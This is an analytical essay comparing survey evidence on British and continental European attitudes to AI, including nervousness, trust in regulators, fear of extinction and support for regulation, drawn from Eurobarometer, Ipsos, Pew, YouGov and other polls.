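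The 15% favour "as few as possible" restrictions on AI development, which leaves room for some, so outright opponents of AI regulation must be rarer still. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) overstates this group's position by describing it as favouring development without restrictions.

This is better evidence of demand for regulation than the 84%, because respondents had to reject an alternative and accept a drawback. But the drawback was small and affected AI developers. Respondents did not have to accept more expensive software or a longer wait for a medical tool, whereas anyone who preferred light regulation had to explicitly accept safety risks. YouGov's trade-off question presents slower AI development as the drawback of regulation, which probably makes regulation harder to choose.

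"Safety" can also cover many different concerns. The European Commission's announcement, *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026), reports the 80% alongside people's reasons for not using AI, chiefly privacy (39%), inaccurate information (36%) and ethical problems or misuse (32%). These reasons suggest what many respondents had in mind, though someone afraid of a system escaping human control would have given the same answer about safety.

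The same announcement reports that 87% saw online manipulation as a threat to democracy. The Brussels Times misreported this as the share who think AI threatens democracy. The question also covered disinformation and foreign interference, and mentioned AI-generated content and deepfakes only among its examples, so the 87% doesn't measure unease about AI.

By coincidence, the UK government found that winter that 80% of UK adults wanted legislation to make AI safer. The UK share might well have been lower if people had faced the choice the Commission offered, so the matching figures aren't evidence that the two publics want regulation equally.

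### Britain beside the EU in autumn 2024

The science survey, Special Eurobarometer 557, is a rare official like-for-like comparison of British and continental opinion. Between 12 September and 10 October 2024, Verian interviewed 34,207 people in the 27 EU member states and eight other countries, including the UK. It chose respondents by broadly the same random method everywhere. British interviews were face to face, as were most on the continent.

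| | UK (%) | EU average (%) | Lowest member state (%) | Highest member state (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on our way of life in the next 20 years | 55 | 55 | Romania 40 | Malta 69 |
| AI and automation will create more jobs than they eliminate | 21 | 30 | France and Sweden 19 | Italy 48 |
| Applications of science and technology can threaten human rights | 51 | 56 | Romania 44 | Spain 69 |
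| Science makes our ways of life change too fast | 46 | 63 | Denmark and the Netherlands 43 | Greece 90 |
| Feel well informed about the benefits of AI in science | 51 | 37 | Portugal 26 | Netherlands 66 |

On the first question, the survey's best measure of general unease, 55% of UK respondents were optimistic, the same as the EU average and 11 points more than in France (44%). With samples of about 1,000, the gap with France is too large to be chance. Views also differed widely within the EU, with Denmark at 67% and Austria at 45%.

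Ten months later, YouGov found Britain the least positive of six European countries about whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, just below France. Part of the difference must come from the questions and how the pollsters recruited people. Part may also reflect a real change in opinion, because the ONS recorded a marked rise in British worry about AI between August 2024 and June 2026. If so, Britons became gloomy about AI well after the Bletchley Park summit, and the Eurobarometer result is the better guide to the public opinion ministers faced in 2023.

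Britons were already 9 points more pessimistic about jobs than the EU average, a gap well outside the margin of error. The French and the Swedes were just as pessimistic as Britons, and Italians stood out much more.

The public-gap account predicts that continental respondents worry more about rights than British ones do. They did on the human rights question, by 5 points, which is slightly more than sampling error would usually produce, and Spain was 18 points above the UK. But the question was about science and technology in general, and 51% of UK respondents were worried too. YouGov later found that Britons were more troubled than continental respondents by AI's effects on jobs, culture and democracy, which suggests the opposite pattern.

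Respondents in the UK also felt better informed than most about what AI could do for science, and fewer of them thought that science changes life too fast. In the EU as a whole, 38% trusted AI-assisted research, 25% distrusted it and 35% did neither. Half of EU respondents agreed that AI would help scientists solve problems such as climate change and serious diseases, and 16% disagreed.

In the report, the share of UK respondents who expected AI to have a positive effect was 13 points lower than in 2021, while the EU average fell by 6. The larger British fall may reflect a change in survey method, rather than Britons turning against AI faster than their neighbours after ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023. The British interviews in 2021 took place online because of Covid. The Commission lists ten EU countries whose method also changed completely, and they include the three with the largest falls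 in optimism about AI: Luxembourg (15 points), Latvia (14) and Ireland (14).

British optimism also fell by 11 points for nanotechnology, 12 for space exploration and 10 for brain enhancement, and the share of Britons who thought that science and technology had a good influence on society fell by 11. Because these declines are similar to the 13-point fall for AI, most of that fall probably came from the change of method.

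### Before Brexit

Eurobarometer surveys covered attitudes to robots in 2012 and 2014, and Special Eurobarometer 460 added AI in March 2017 (Participation Pool's *Eurobarometer “Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life”* (2017)). Britain was still an EU member at the time. In the 2014 survey, almost two thirds of respondents viewed robots positively, though acceptance was declining (Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015)).

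In 2017, 68% of nearly 30,000 people interviewed face to face in 28 countries thought robots and AI were good for society, according to Innovators Magazine. The Commission's 2024 report also implies a 2017 average of 68%. If that figure is for the 27 countries that remain in the EU, excluding Britain changed the average by less than one point. Britain had about 13% of the population of the 28, so the share of Britons with this view must have been within about 8 points of the share in the other countries (1 divided by 0.13 is 7.7). If the Commission simply reused the 28-country average, this calculation doesn't work.

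Subtracting the changes the Commission reports from the 2024 results also gives 2017 figures for continental countries. In 2017, about 55% of the French and 82% of Danes had a positive view of robots and AI, compared with 53% and 86% in 2024. The wording of the question changed between the surveys, so small changes in the results mean little. But France and Denmark were evidently almost 30 points apart long before ChatGPT was released.

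For the EU as a whole, the same method gives these results:

| | March 2017 (%) | Spring 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI are good for society | 68 | 63 |
| They will destroy more jobs than they create | 74 | 66 |
| They require careful management | 88 | 84 |

Agreement that AI needs careful management was higher six years before the extinction statement than a year after it, so the warnings of 2023 do not explain the change. Fear for jobs fell over the same period in 25 of the 27 member states, most of all in Germany, where the share expecting a net loss of jobs dropped from 72% to 53%. Over those seven years, the EU public became slightly less convinced that AI was good for society and also less afraid that it would take people's jobs, and a single scale of "fear of AI" cannot represent both changes.

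### No question about catastrophe

None of the AI questions in the two 2024 surveys mentions extinction, loss of control or any kind of disaster. The autumn survey comes closest with a statement that scientists' knowledge gives them "a power that makes them dangerous". 52% of EU respondents agreed, 6 points more than in 2021, but the statement could apply equally to work on viruses or weapons. The AI findings the Commission highlighted from its 2026 survey concern regulation, privacy, accuracy and misuse.

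These omissions are evidence of what officials wanted to know. The employment department asked about monitoring and recruitment because it was responsible for law on those subjects, and the research department wanted to know whether people trusted science. Neither had an obvious reason to use interview time to ask about human extinction.

Almost every Eurobarometer question about AI came with a fixed set of answers, so respondents who feared superhuman machines had no way of telling the interviewer. The results therefore don't show that people on the continent had never thought of an AI catastrophe. Verian reports that 35% of EU respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on life over the next 20 years. That group presumably includes anyone who expected a catastrophe in that time, but the answers don't separate them from people worried about their jobs or fake news. When YouGov and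 Public First asked about extinction, continental respondents did name AI as a threat.

The British government's surveys did not ask about extinction either, so the two administrations were more alike in their surveys than in their speeches. The British tracker did, however, offer loss of control as an answer, and a third of UK adults chose it. In the official reports, Britons worry about losing control of machines, while EU citizens worry about privacy and surveillance at work. This contrast does not establish that the publics differ, because neither of the Commission's 2024 surveys offered loss of control as an answer.

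## Ipsos and Pew: is Britain more uneasy about AI in general?

Private organisations do most of the polling that compares general unease about AI in Britain and on the continent. Ipsos and Pew Research Center each surveyed Britain and much of the continent in early 2025, with their own questions. Ipsos found Britons far more nervous than continental Europeans, while Pew found them only slightly more concerned, and less concerned than Italians or Greeks.

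### Nervous and excited

Ipsos, a market research company based in France, runs its AI Monitor every spring on its own online platform. For the latest edition, it interviewed 23,532 people in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April, most of them aged 16 to 74 (Ipsos 2026, the German release). The samples were about 1,000 each in Great Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, and 500 each in Poland, Sweden and Hungary. The survey leaves out people aged 75 or over and people who aren't online.

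Respondents say whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous, and separately whether such products make them excited, so they can agree with both. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons were nervous and 29% excited in 2026, compared with averages of 50% and 51% across all 32 countries.

The table gives the percentages who agreed in the three previous years, from Ipsos (2025). The last row is a simple average of the seven continental countries.

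| | Nervous 2023 | Nervous 2024 | Nervous 2025 | Excited 2023 | Excited 2024 | Excited 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 65 | 64 | 61 | 42 | 38 | 37 |
| Sweden | 53 | 56 | 55 | 32 | 36 | 34 |
| Netherlands | 50 | 49 | 52 | 42 | 40 | 39 |
| Spain | 51 | 48 | 51 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| France | 52 | 49 | 50 | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Germany | 46 | 44 | 46 | 43 | 46 | 45 |
| Italy | 50 | 43 | 44 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
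| Poland | 38 | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 | 49 |
| Continental average | 49 | 47 | 48 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

Britain was the most nervous of the eight countries every year, and led the continental average by 16 points in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Its smallest lead over any one country, 6 points over Sweden in 2025, is just outside the margin of error, but Britain also led Sweden in the other two years.

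The 2023 figures matter most for choosing between the two accounts, because Ipsos published them in the middle of that year, before the Bletchley Park summit. British ministers were already addressing a more nervous public than French or German ministers were. This is the strongest evidence so far for the public-gap account, though it concerns general unease about AI rather than fear of extinction. It is also evidence against the idea that Britain was about as uneasy as its neighbours until British opinion soured in 2025.

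But in 2023 Britons were about as excited as continental Europeans, and more excited than the French. The share of Britons who were excited later fell, while the continental average stayed at 43%. People can be both nervous and optimistic, which may be why Eurobarometer found in 2024 that UK respondents were as likely as those in the EU to expect AI to have a positive effect on life.

Ipsos (2024) reports that nervousness about AI in 2023 was an average of 12 points higher than in the previous survey, 18 months earlier. It had risen in Britain and in every other country with earlier figures. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

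### Is the gap growing?

Britain and Germany are the easiest pair to track into 2026. The table adds a third statement from the survey, that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Its 2022 figures are the 2025 results minus the changes Stanford HAI reports, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Agree (%) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous: Britain | – | 65 | 64 | 61 | 62 |
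| Nervous: Germany | – | 46 | 44 | 46 | 41 |
| Excited: Britain | – | 42 | 38 | 37 | 29 |
| Excited: Germany | – | 43 | 46 | 45 | 37 |
| More benefits than drawbacks: Britain | 38 | 46 | 46 | 43 | 38 |
| More benefits than drawbacks: Germany | 37 | 42 | 47 | 49 | 37 |

The gap in nervousness grew from 15 to 21 points between 2025 and 2026, mostly because Germans became less nervous. The margin of error on that change is also about 6 points, because it is calculated from four samples of about 1,000 people each. The gap was 19 points in 2023, so it has changed little since then.

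Excitement fell by 8 points in both Britain and Germany in the past year, so the gap stayed at 8 points. German agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks fell by 12 points in a year, and the two countries are now a point apart on that question, as they were before ChatGPT. British and German opinion therefore isn't clearly diverging. Both publics have become less enthusiastic, but Germans haven't become more nervous.

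Other British surveys show opinion of AI worsening at very different rates. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. The ONS figure for Great Britain rose from 26% to 38% over almost the same period. Only a difference in method could explain such a large gap between the two surveys' levels. Nervousness in the Ipsos series fell slightly, so Britons may have become more disappointed with AI rather than more afraid of it.

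### Why Germans are less nervous

The 21-point gap in nervousness is hard to reconcile with other answers from the same 2026 survey, which were similar in Britain and Germany. Only 14% of people in each country expected AI to improve the job market. On the national economy, 18% of Britons and 21% of Germans expected an improvement, and about a third in each country said AI products had already profoundly changed their daily lives. British workers were somewhat more likely than German workers to think AI would replace their job within five years (22% against 16%), but this gap is much smaller than the one in nervousness.

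Perhaps Britons react more strongly to the same expectations. Translation may also explain the difference. In the German questionnaire, AI products *machen mich nervös*, a literal translation of "make me nervous". But *nervös* may suggest jitters more than apprehension, so a German who is quietly worried about AI might disagree with the statement.

Ireland allows a partial test of why Britons are nervous, because the Irish answer in English but live under the EU's AI Act. In 2025, 64% of them were nervous about AI, 3 points more than in Britain. Ipsos groups both countries with the United States, Canada and Australia as an "Anglosphere" in which nervousness exceeds excitement, and YouGov also found English-speaking countries more negative about AI than Western European ones. Language or shared media could explain this pattern. The Irish result is also some evidence against the idea that the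 British government's approach grew out of a distinctively British mood, since the Irish felt similarly and their leaders helped to pass the AI Act.

### Pew's telephone survey

Between January and April 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed adults by phone in the UK and nine continental countries. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The first three columns below come from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). The last column repeats the 2025 nervousness figures from Ipsos, which didn't survey Greece.

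| | More concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) | Nervous, Ipsos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 44 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | – |
| UK / Great Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | 61 |
| Spain | 39 | 38 | 19 | 51 |
| Poland | 37 | 42 | 15 | 40 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 50 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 48 | 16 | 52 |
| Hungary | 33 | 47 | 18 | 55 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 55 |
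| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 46 |

Pew's telephone survey ranks countries differently from Ipsos's online survey. Italians were the most concerned public in the Pew survey but among the least nervous in the Ipsos one, and Sweden's rank differed by almost as much in the opposite direction. The rank correlation across the nine shared countries is about −0.2, where 1 would mean the same order in both surveys and 0 would mean unrelated orders.

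Britain's lead over the same seven continental countries also shrinks, from 13 points for nervousness to about 3 points for being mainly concerned. If the telephone samples had about 1,000 people each, the UK's 4-point difference from France is within the margin of error, while its 10-point difference from Germany is well outside it. Both surveys therefore suggest that Britons are more uneasy than Germans, but only one suggests that they are more uneasy than Italians.

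Pew's middle option accounts for much of the difference in levels. In its phone survey, British respondents who felt both worried and hopeful could choose "equally concerned and excited", as 46% did. In Ipsos's online survey, they had to say whether AI products made them nervous. If about half of that 46% would have said yes, Pew's 39% and Ipsos's 61% are consistent.

That can't explain Italy, where fewer people were nervous (44%) than were *mainly* concerned (50%). Taking away a middle option should increase the share expressing unease. Accounting for excitement doesn't resolve the discrepancy either, because more Italians were excited than nervous in the online survey, while on the phone the mainly concerned outnumbered the mainly excited by four to one.

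Age is a better candidate, since the telephone survey included people aged 75 or over. Poushter and colleagues found that 58% of Italians aged 50 or over were mainly concerned, compared with 34% of those under 35. The gap in the UK was smaller, at 46% to 31%. Leaving out the oldest people should therefore make Italy look less concerned relative to Britain. But young Italians were still the most concerned young adults in the ten countries, so age is only part of the explanation.

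Britain's lead was largest among people under 35, where the UK was about 7 points above the average of the nine continental countries. Among people aged 50 or over, it was less than 2 points above. The 7-point figure is a rough estimate, because samples of young people in one country are small. Even so, a survey that excludes the oldest respondents will tend to exaggerate how much Britain stands out.

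Ipsos and Pew also worded their questions differently. Someone can be concerned about AI spreading through daily life without feeling nervous about a chatbot or a shopping app. Translation could easily change the order of countries that are only a few points apart, but only a very poor translation could move Italy from near the bottom to the top.

### Trust in the people who regulate AI

Ipsos suggests that people may be more nervous where they don't trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, and gives the United States as an example. Britain appears to fit this pattern, since only 39% of Britons trusted their government to do so. Yet the telephone survey found that 57% of UK adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

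| | Trust own country, Pew (%) | Trust the EU, Pew (%) | Trust own government, Ipsos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 49 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 68 | 48 |
| UK / Great Britain | 57 | 56 | 39 |
| Hungary | 56 | 56 | 33 |
| Spain | 55 | 61 | 55 |
| Sweden | 55 | 54 | 46 |
| Poland | 53 | 44 | 61 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 42 |
| Italy | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | – |

The two questions sound alike but measure different things. In the phone survey, people chose between a lot of trust, some trust, not too much and none, and the published total includes those who chose "some". They also rated their *country*, which could mean its regulators, courts or experts, whereas the online statement mentioned the *government*. Someone who dislikes the party in power might trust their country but not its government.

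Individuals who are uneasy about AI are nonetheless less likely to trust their country to regulate it. In the UK, 67% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the country to regulate it, compared with 47% of those who were mainly concerned. Distrust of regulators could make people worry about AI, or people who dislike AI could doubt that anybody can control it.

The trust figures also help to explain why the two surveys ordered the countries so differently. In Italy and Poland, the online survey found more trust than the telephone survey and ranked the public lower for unease. In Hungary, it found much less trust and ranked the public higher. The wording of the question about nervousness wouldn't have changed answers about trust, so the two organisations probably reached different kinds of Italians, Poles and Hungarians. Eurobarometer's home interviews in autumn 2024 found Italians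 the most optimistic public in the EU about AI and jobs, so the more uneasy Italian sample in the telephone survey looks like the unusual one.

Britons trusted the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trusted their own country, and more than the French, Poles, Italians or Greeks trusted the EU. Poushter and colleagues report that 46% of people in the UK with a favourable view of Reform UK trusted the EU on AI, compared with 63% of those with an unfavourable view. Even so, if opinion was similar in 2023, the British government's separate approach to AI can't have been a response to general public distrust of European regulation.

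In the 2025 online survey, 33% of Britons trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data. Swedes (29%) and the French (31%) were slightly less trusting, but the share was 39% in the Netherlands, 41% in Germany and at least 50% in Spain, Poland and Italy. In both Britain and France, 38% trusted AI not to discriminate, a higher share than in Sweden and the Netherlands but well below those in Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland. Contrary to the public-gap account, then, Britons were at least as worried about rights as most of the continental publics whose governments had made rights central to the law.

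### Mandate's nine-country poll

In a 2026 survey by the pollster Mandate, Britons were again gloomier about AI than continental Europeans. Social Europe reports that Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the UK and seven continental countries, and that 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% across the continental countries and 50% of Americans. With samples this large, the 11-point difference between Britain and the continent is far too large to be chance. The Digital Sociology Research Centre gives fuller results in a Hungarian-language summary.

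Part of the difference may come from how many people have made up their minds. If 43% of the whole continental sample was neutral or undecided, roughly as in the five countries with published figures, about 61% of those with an opinion thought the effects were negative. The British share would be the same if 25% of Britons were neutral or undecided, higher if more were, and lower if fewer were.

The article explains the gap partly by arguing that job losses blamed on AI have not yet begun on the continent and that data centres have met less local opposition there than in the United States. The second reason explains American opinion better than British opinion. Mandate also found that only 37% of Britons used a chatbot every week, compared with 65% of Spaniards. The article takes this as a sign of British scepticism, but Britons may also remain sceptical because they have less experience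 with chatbots.

It also describes hostility to AI on the left as Anglo-American. Majorities of progressive voters in the United States and the UK, up to 57%, saw AI as harmful, while positive and neutral answers were more common among similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. If the difference between countries is largest on the left, that difference is hard to connect with Sunak's summit, since he led a Conservative government.

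### Divisions within each country

The telephone survey's UK results support the elite-gap account's prediction that opinion differs more within countries than between them. Poushter and colleagues found that 47% of British women were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 32% of men. The gap between people aged 50 or over and those under 35 was also 15 points. The largest gap between the UK and any of the nine continental countries was 11 points, with Italy.

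In Greece the age gap reached 41 points, with 18% of young people and 59% of older people mainly concerned about AI. Young Greeks were much closer to young Germans (20%) than to older Greeks.

The online results fit this prediction less well. The 21-point gap in nervousness between Britain and Germany is larger than either of the British gaps in the telephone survey, though it comes from a different question.

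Florian Stoeckel's team at the University of Exeter studied divisions of this kind in spring 2025, by asking people in eight countries whether generative AI was an opportunity or a threat for their job security. On average, a third saw an opportunity, a third a threat and a third both. The largest divisions in the UK were by use and by class:

| UK group | See generative AI as a threat to their job security (%) |
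|---|---|
| Non-users / users | 48 / 21 |
| Working class / middle or upper class | 58 / 32 |
| Women / men | 41 / 34 |

In Hungary, 29% of non-users and 16% of users saw a threat, so the national figure must lie between the two. The British figure must be about 37 or 38%, given the results for women and men. The two countries therefore differ by between 8 and 22 points. In Britain, the gaps between users and non-users and between classes are larger than that whatever the exact Hungarian figure, while the gap between women and men is smaller.

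The similarity of these divisions across countries gives the elite-gap account only limited support. If every group in Britain were 20 points more worried than the same group in Germany, the divisions would be identical, but the British public would be much more worried. For the account to hold, levels of worry must also be similar, and non-users in Britain and Hungary were 19 points apart.

Differences in AI use might explain some of the difference between countries. In Britain, the share who feel threatened by AI is 27 points lower among users than among non-users. If use caused that whole gap, then Britain's lower weekly chatbot use, which Mandate put 28 points below Spain's, would make Britons about 8 points more likely than Spaniards to feel threatened. That estimate is probably too high, because people who feel threatened by AI are also less likely to try it, and the Exeter researchers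 call for more work on the relationship.

### From nervous to afraid of extinction

The 62% of Britons who are nervous agreed with a statement about products and services that use AI, so they may not be receptive to warnings about human extinction. Someone who only distrusts a bank's chatbot could agree with that statement. The extract from the questionnaire that Ipsos published with its 2026 German results has no question about catastrophe. Ipsos connects British nervousness with data privacy, bias, jobs and the economy. Deltapoll's June 2026 survey for King's College London found that 42% of UK adults deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security.

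In early to mid 2025, 61% of Britons said AI products made them nervous. A few months later, in August, at most 16% named AI as a likely cause of extinction. Even if everyone who named AI was nervous, about three quarters of nervous Britons did not name it. Some of them may still have worried about extinction from AI but ranked other causes higher.

The two attitudes have sometimes moved together. Between the surveys before ChatGPT's release and those of mid-2023, nervousness rose in every country Ipsos had tracked, and the share of Britons naming AI as a cause of extinction more than doubled. The two may be linked, but ChatGPT's release and months of news about AI could have increased each separately.

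Comparing countries gives less reason to expect a link, because nervousness about AI would have been a poor guide to which publics feared catastrophe. In Public First's 2026 poll, France was almost level with Britain in the share of adults who saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, despite being 11 points less nervous in 2025. Spain was as nervous as France in 2025 but clearly less worried about destruction. In the UK, the share who saw that risk was close to the share who were nervous, which might suggest that they were largely the same people, but the two shares did not match in France. The surveys were more than a year apart, and four countries are very few.

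Age is a clearer test, though the evidence is American. In the United States, 54% of adults aged 50 or over were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 47% of those under 35. But on YouGov's list of causes of extinction, Americans under 30 were almost twice as likely to choose AI as those aged 65 or over.

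## The same regulation question in Britain and seven EU countries

In late 2025 YouGov asked adults in Britain, seven EU countries and several other places to choose between two statements. One was that it is more important for governments to "put effective regulations in place, even if this slows down the development of AI". The other was that it is more important that new technology "can be developed freely, even if this means that the industry is less regulated".

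Majorities chose regulation in all eight countries, and the British majority was the largest. The table combines figures from English and colleagues with YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025) for Germany and its equivalent results for Romania. The last column leaves out people who answered "don't know".

| Country | Fieldwork | Regulation (%) | Free development (%) | Don't know (%) | Regulation, among those who chose (%) |
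|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Late 2025 | 78 | 8 | about 14 | 91 |
| Spain | September 2025 | 73 | 16 | about 11 | 82 |
| France, Italy, Netherlands, Poland (each) | September 2025 | 59 to 73 | 11 to 19 | 8 to 30 | 76 to 87 |
| Germany | 23 September to 1 October 2025 | 59 | 19 | 22 | 76 |
| Romania | 23 September to 1 October 2025 | 55 | 20 | 26 | 73 |

The row for France, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland shows limits rather than results. YouGov gives a range of 55 to 73% for regulation and 11 to 20% for free development across the seven EU countries. *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations* (Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz, 2025) reports that support for regulation was highest in Spain and lowest in Romania and Germany, so support in the other four must lie between the German and Spanish figures. Those limits put the average for the seven between 60 and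 68%, which means support in Britain was 10 to 18 points higher.

Britain's smallest lead, 5 points over Spain, is probably real. With samples of just over 2,000 in Britain and about 1,000 in Spain, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, or 4 with a typical allowance for weighting. But Spain was much closer to Britain than to Germany, so the results don't show a simple split between Britain and the continent.

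The wording probably inflates support for regulation. Few people want *ineffective* regulations, and a person who dislikes rules won't see a less regulated industry as a drawback. This bias should be similar in every country, though, so it affects the comparison between countries less than the level of support in each. Eurobarometer found 80% support for careful regulation in early 2026 when the choice had a smaller drawback, which shows how far the wording can move the EU figure.

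### Repeats in 2026

On 19 February 2026 YouGov asked 4,668 British adults a question that began with the same words as the one in the German and Romanian questionnaires. The answers in *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI), which of the following* (2026) split 79%, 8% and 13%. The answer choices could have been different, but all three shares are within about a point of the earlier British result, so this was almost certainly the same question. The one-point rise is within the margin of error of about 2 points, so British opinion was stable over the winter.

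YouGov doesn't appear to have repeated the question since the incidents of mid-2026. Its *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked a narrower question on 25 September, about whether AI companies could control their models and stop people using them to hack confidential data. The nearest substitute is the Opinium poll that LBC published that month, in which 69% of UK adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less.

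The 69% and 79% come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show a fall in support. Someone who thinks the current amount of regulation is right would probably choose regulation over free development in YouGov's poll, but wouldn't ask for more regulation in Opinium's. The small share who took the opposite view is easier to compare, and it was similar in both polls.

### Do Britons want regulation because they dislike AI?

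Support for regulation can be high even where people view AI favourably. In Spain, 37% of people were positive about AI and 20% were negative, the most favourable result in the study along with Romania's, yet 73% chose regulation. This makes it harder to attribute Britons' support for regulation to dislike of AI, although they are among the most negative publics in YouGov's surveys.

Romania adds to the problem. Romanians felt much the same about AI as Spaniards did, with 37% positive and 18% negative, yet the two countries were 18 points apart on regulation. (English and colleagues print 27% for the positive share, but YouGov's table has 37%, which is also the sum of its two parts.) France is also an exception. The French were the most sceptical of the seven EU publics about AI's effect on society, with 44% negative and 31% positive, but they can't have been keener on regulation than the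 Spanish. Americans were about as negative about AI as Britons, but their support for regulation, at 71%, was slightly below Spain's.

By a rough calculation, dislike of AI could contribute at most about 6 points to Britain's 19-point lead over Germany. Suppose that all the Germans who felt negative about AI, 29% of the sample, chose regulation. Then 42% of the other Germans must have chosen it too, to bring the total to 59%. In August 2025, up to 39% of Britons felt negative about AI. If as many Germans had felt negative, the German total would rise to about 65%, still 13 points below Britain's. This overstates the effect of dislike, since some people who dislike AI surely didn't choose regulation.

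The party results show the same pattern. In Germany, 22% of Green voters were negative about AI and 76% favoured regulation, compared with 37% and 52% of voters for the far-right AfD. In Romania, 48% of people who had voted for the liberal Save Romania Union were positive about AI, well above the national average, and 74% wanted regulation. These groups have only 100 to 170 respondents each, but the German gap on regulation is about twice its margin of error. Attitudes to government, business and expertise probably affect support for regulation more than attitudes to the technology do.

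### Do they want a law they don't have?

The EU has its AI Act while Britain has no general AI law, so perhaps continental respondents feel their governments have already dealt with the matter. The statement about putting regulations "in place" might encourage this view, because a German who knows about the Act could reasonably think they already are.

Results from outside the EU provide some support for this idea. Australia (76%) and the United States (71%) have no general national AI law either, and both were well above Germany and Romania. But they are also English-speaking countries where people have a low opinion of AI, so the survey can't separate the effect of having no law from the effect of other things these countries have in common. Ireland could have helped separate them because it is English-speaking and subject to the AI Act, but it wasn't in the survey.

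The EU's AI Act applies in Spain as well as in Germany and Romania, which makes it doubtful that the Act satisfies people. Danish and Dutch people didn't seem satisfied either in an April 2025 survey of six countries by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc and the polling company Glocalities. AlgoSoc reports that citizens didn't want AI rules weakened.

Social media offers another test of whether having a law reduces people's appetite for regulation, because both the EU and Britain already regulate it. English and colleagues found that 63% of the French and 61% of Britons still thought the rules for social media companies were too relaxed, compared with 48% of people in the United States, which has no comparable national law.

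Britain also led when YouGov asked whether the authorities should enforce their regulations on large technology companies even if this risked annoying Donald Trump. Three quarters of Britons said they should, compared with 68% in the Netherlands, 65% in Spain, 64% in Germany, 53% in France and Italy and 43% in Romania. Dislike of Trump accounts for some of this, as English and colleagues point out. But a missing law can't explain the British lead here, because the question assumes that there are already rules to enforce. Britons seem keener than most continental publics on regulating technology companies in general, and the answers to the AI question may simply reflect that.

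### Are they just less often undecided?

Differences in how many people said they didn't know explain part of the gap. Among people who chose one of the two statements, Britain's lead over Germany shrinks from 19 points to 15, and its lead over Romania from 23 to 17. But its lead over Spain grows from 5 points to 9, because slightly fewer Spaniards than Britons were undecided and twice as many wanted free development.

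With undecided respondents left out, Britain's figure is 91%, while France, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland could each reach at most 87%. So Britain leads all seven countries on this measure, and indecision explains perhaps a fifth of its lead over Germany and a quarter of its lead over Romania.

Indecision affects comparisons within countries more than comparisons between them. In Germany, 62% of men and 56% of women chose regulation, while 24% of men and 13% of women wanted free development. The other 14% of men and 30% of women didn't know. If the undecided are left out, women were more likely than men to favour regulation, by 81% to 72%.

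### Who minds slowing down?

People in different countries may also differ in whether they see slower development as a drawback. YouGov's question presents it as a downside of regulation, but someone who thinks technology is moving too fast would see it as a benefit.

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* asked people in the UK and nine EU countries about the pace of technological change in Europe. Over 40% in both Spain and the UK thought it was too fast, more than in any other country surveyed. In Germany only 18% thought so, and 42% thought it was too slow. Germans were also the most willing to spend more public money on AI to stay competitive (40%, compared with 29% overall). These views would explain why optimistic Spaniards and pessimistic Britons both chose regulation, and why Germans were much less inclined to.

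This explanation works better for Spain and Germany than for Britain. In the Commission's survey of autumn 2024, UK respondents were much less likely than EU ones to agree that science makes life change too fast. The two surveys asked different questions, one about technology in Europe and the other about science and people's ways of life, and British worry about AI grew between the two surveys. Still, an explanation isn't secure if it depends on which survey one picks. A YouGov table that split answers to the trade-off question by views on the pace of change would settle the matter fairly easily.

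### What Britons want laws for

The best evidence on this comes from two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *How do people feel about AI?* presents the first survey, of a probability sample of 4,010 adults in Great Britain interviewed in November and December 2022.

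When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% of respondents chose laws and regulations, and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI's decision. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the fieldwork began, and the extinction statement came half a year later. Most of the British demand for AI law therefore existed before anyone in government talked about extinction.

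The survey described 17 uses of AI, so respondents had specific applications in mind rather than AI in general. Driverless cars (72%) and autonomous weapons (71%) worried the most people. Almost two thirds worried that employers would rely too heavily on AI instead of professional judgement when recruiting. But majorities thought 11 of the 17 uses were beneficial, and nine in ten people saw benefits in using AI to detect the risk of cancer. Britons, like Spaniards, evidently want laws on AI while also liking the technology.

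When the institutes repeated the survey in late 2024, the share who said laws would make them more comfortable had risen to 72%, according to the technology news site DIGIT. NatCen describes the same 72% as people who "support laws regulating AI use", which is a slightly stronger claim, because someone can find a law reassuring without thinking it necessary. NatCen also reports that concern had risen for five of the six uses it tracked, with the biggest increase for AI that assesses eligibility for welfare, from 44% to 59%. Two thirds of the public said they had come across harm from AI at least a few times, most often false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) or deepfakes (58%).

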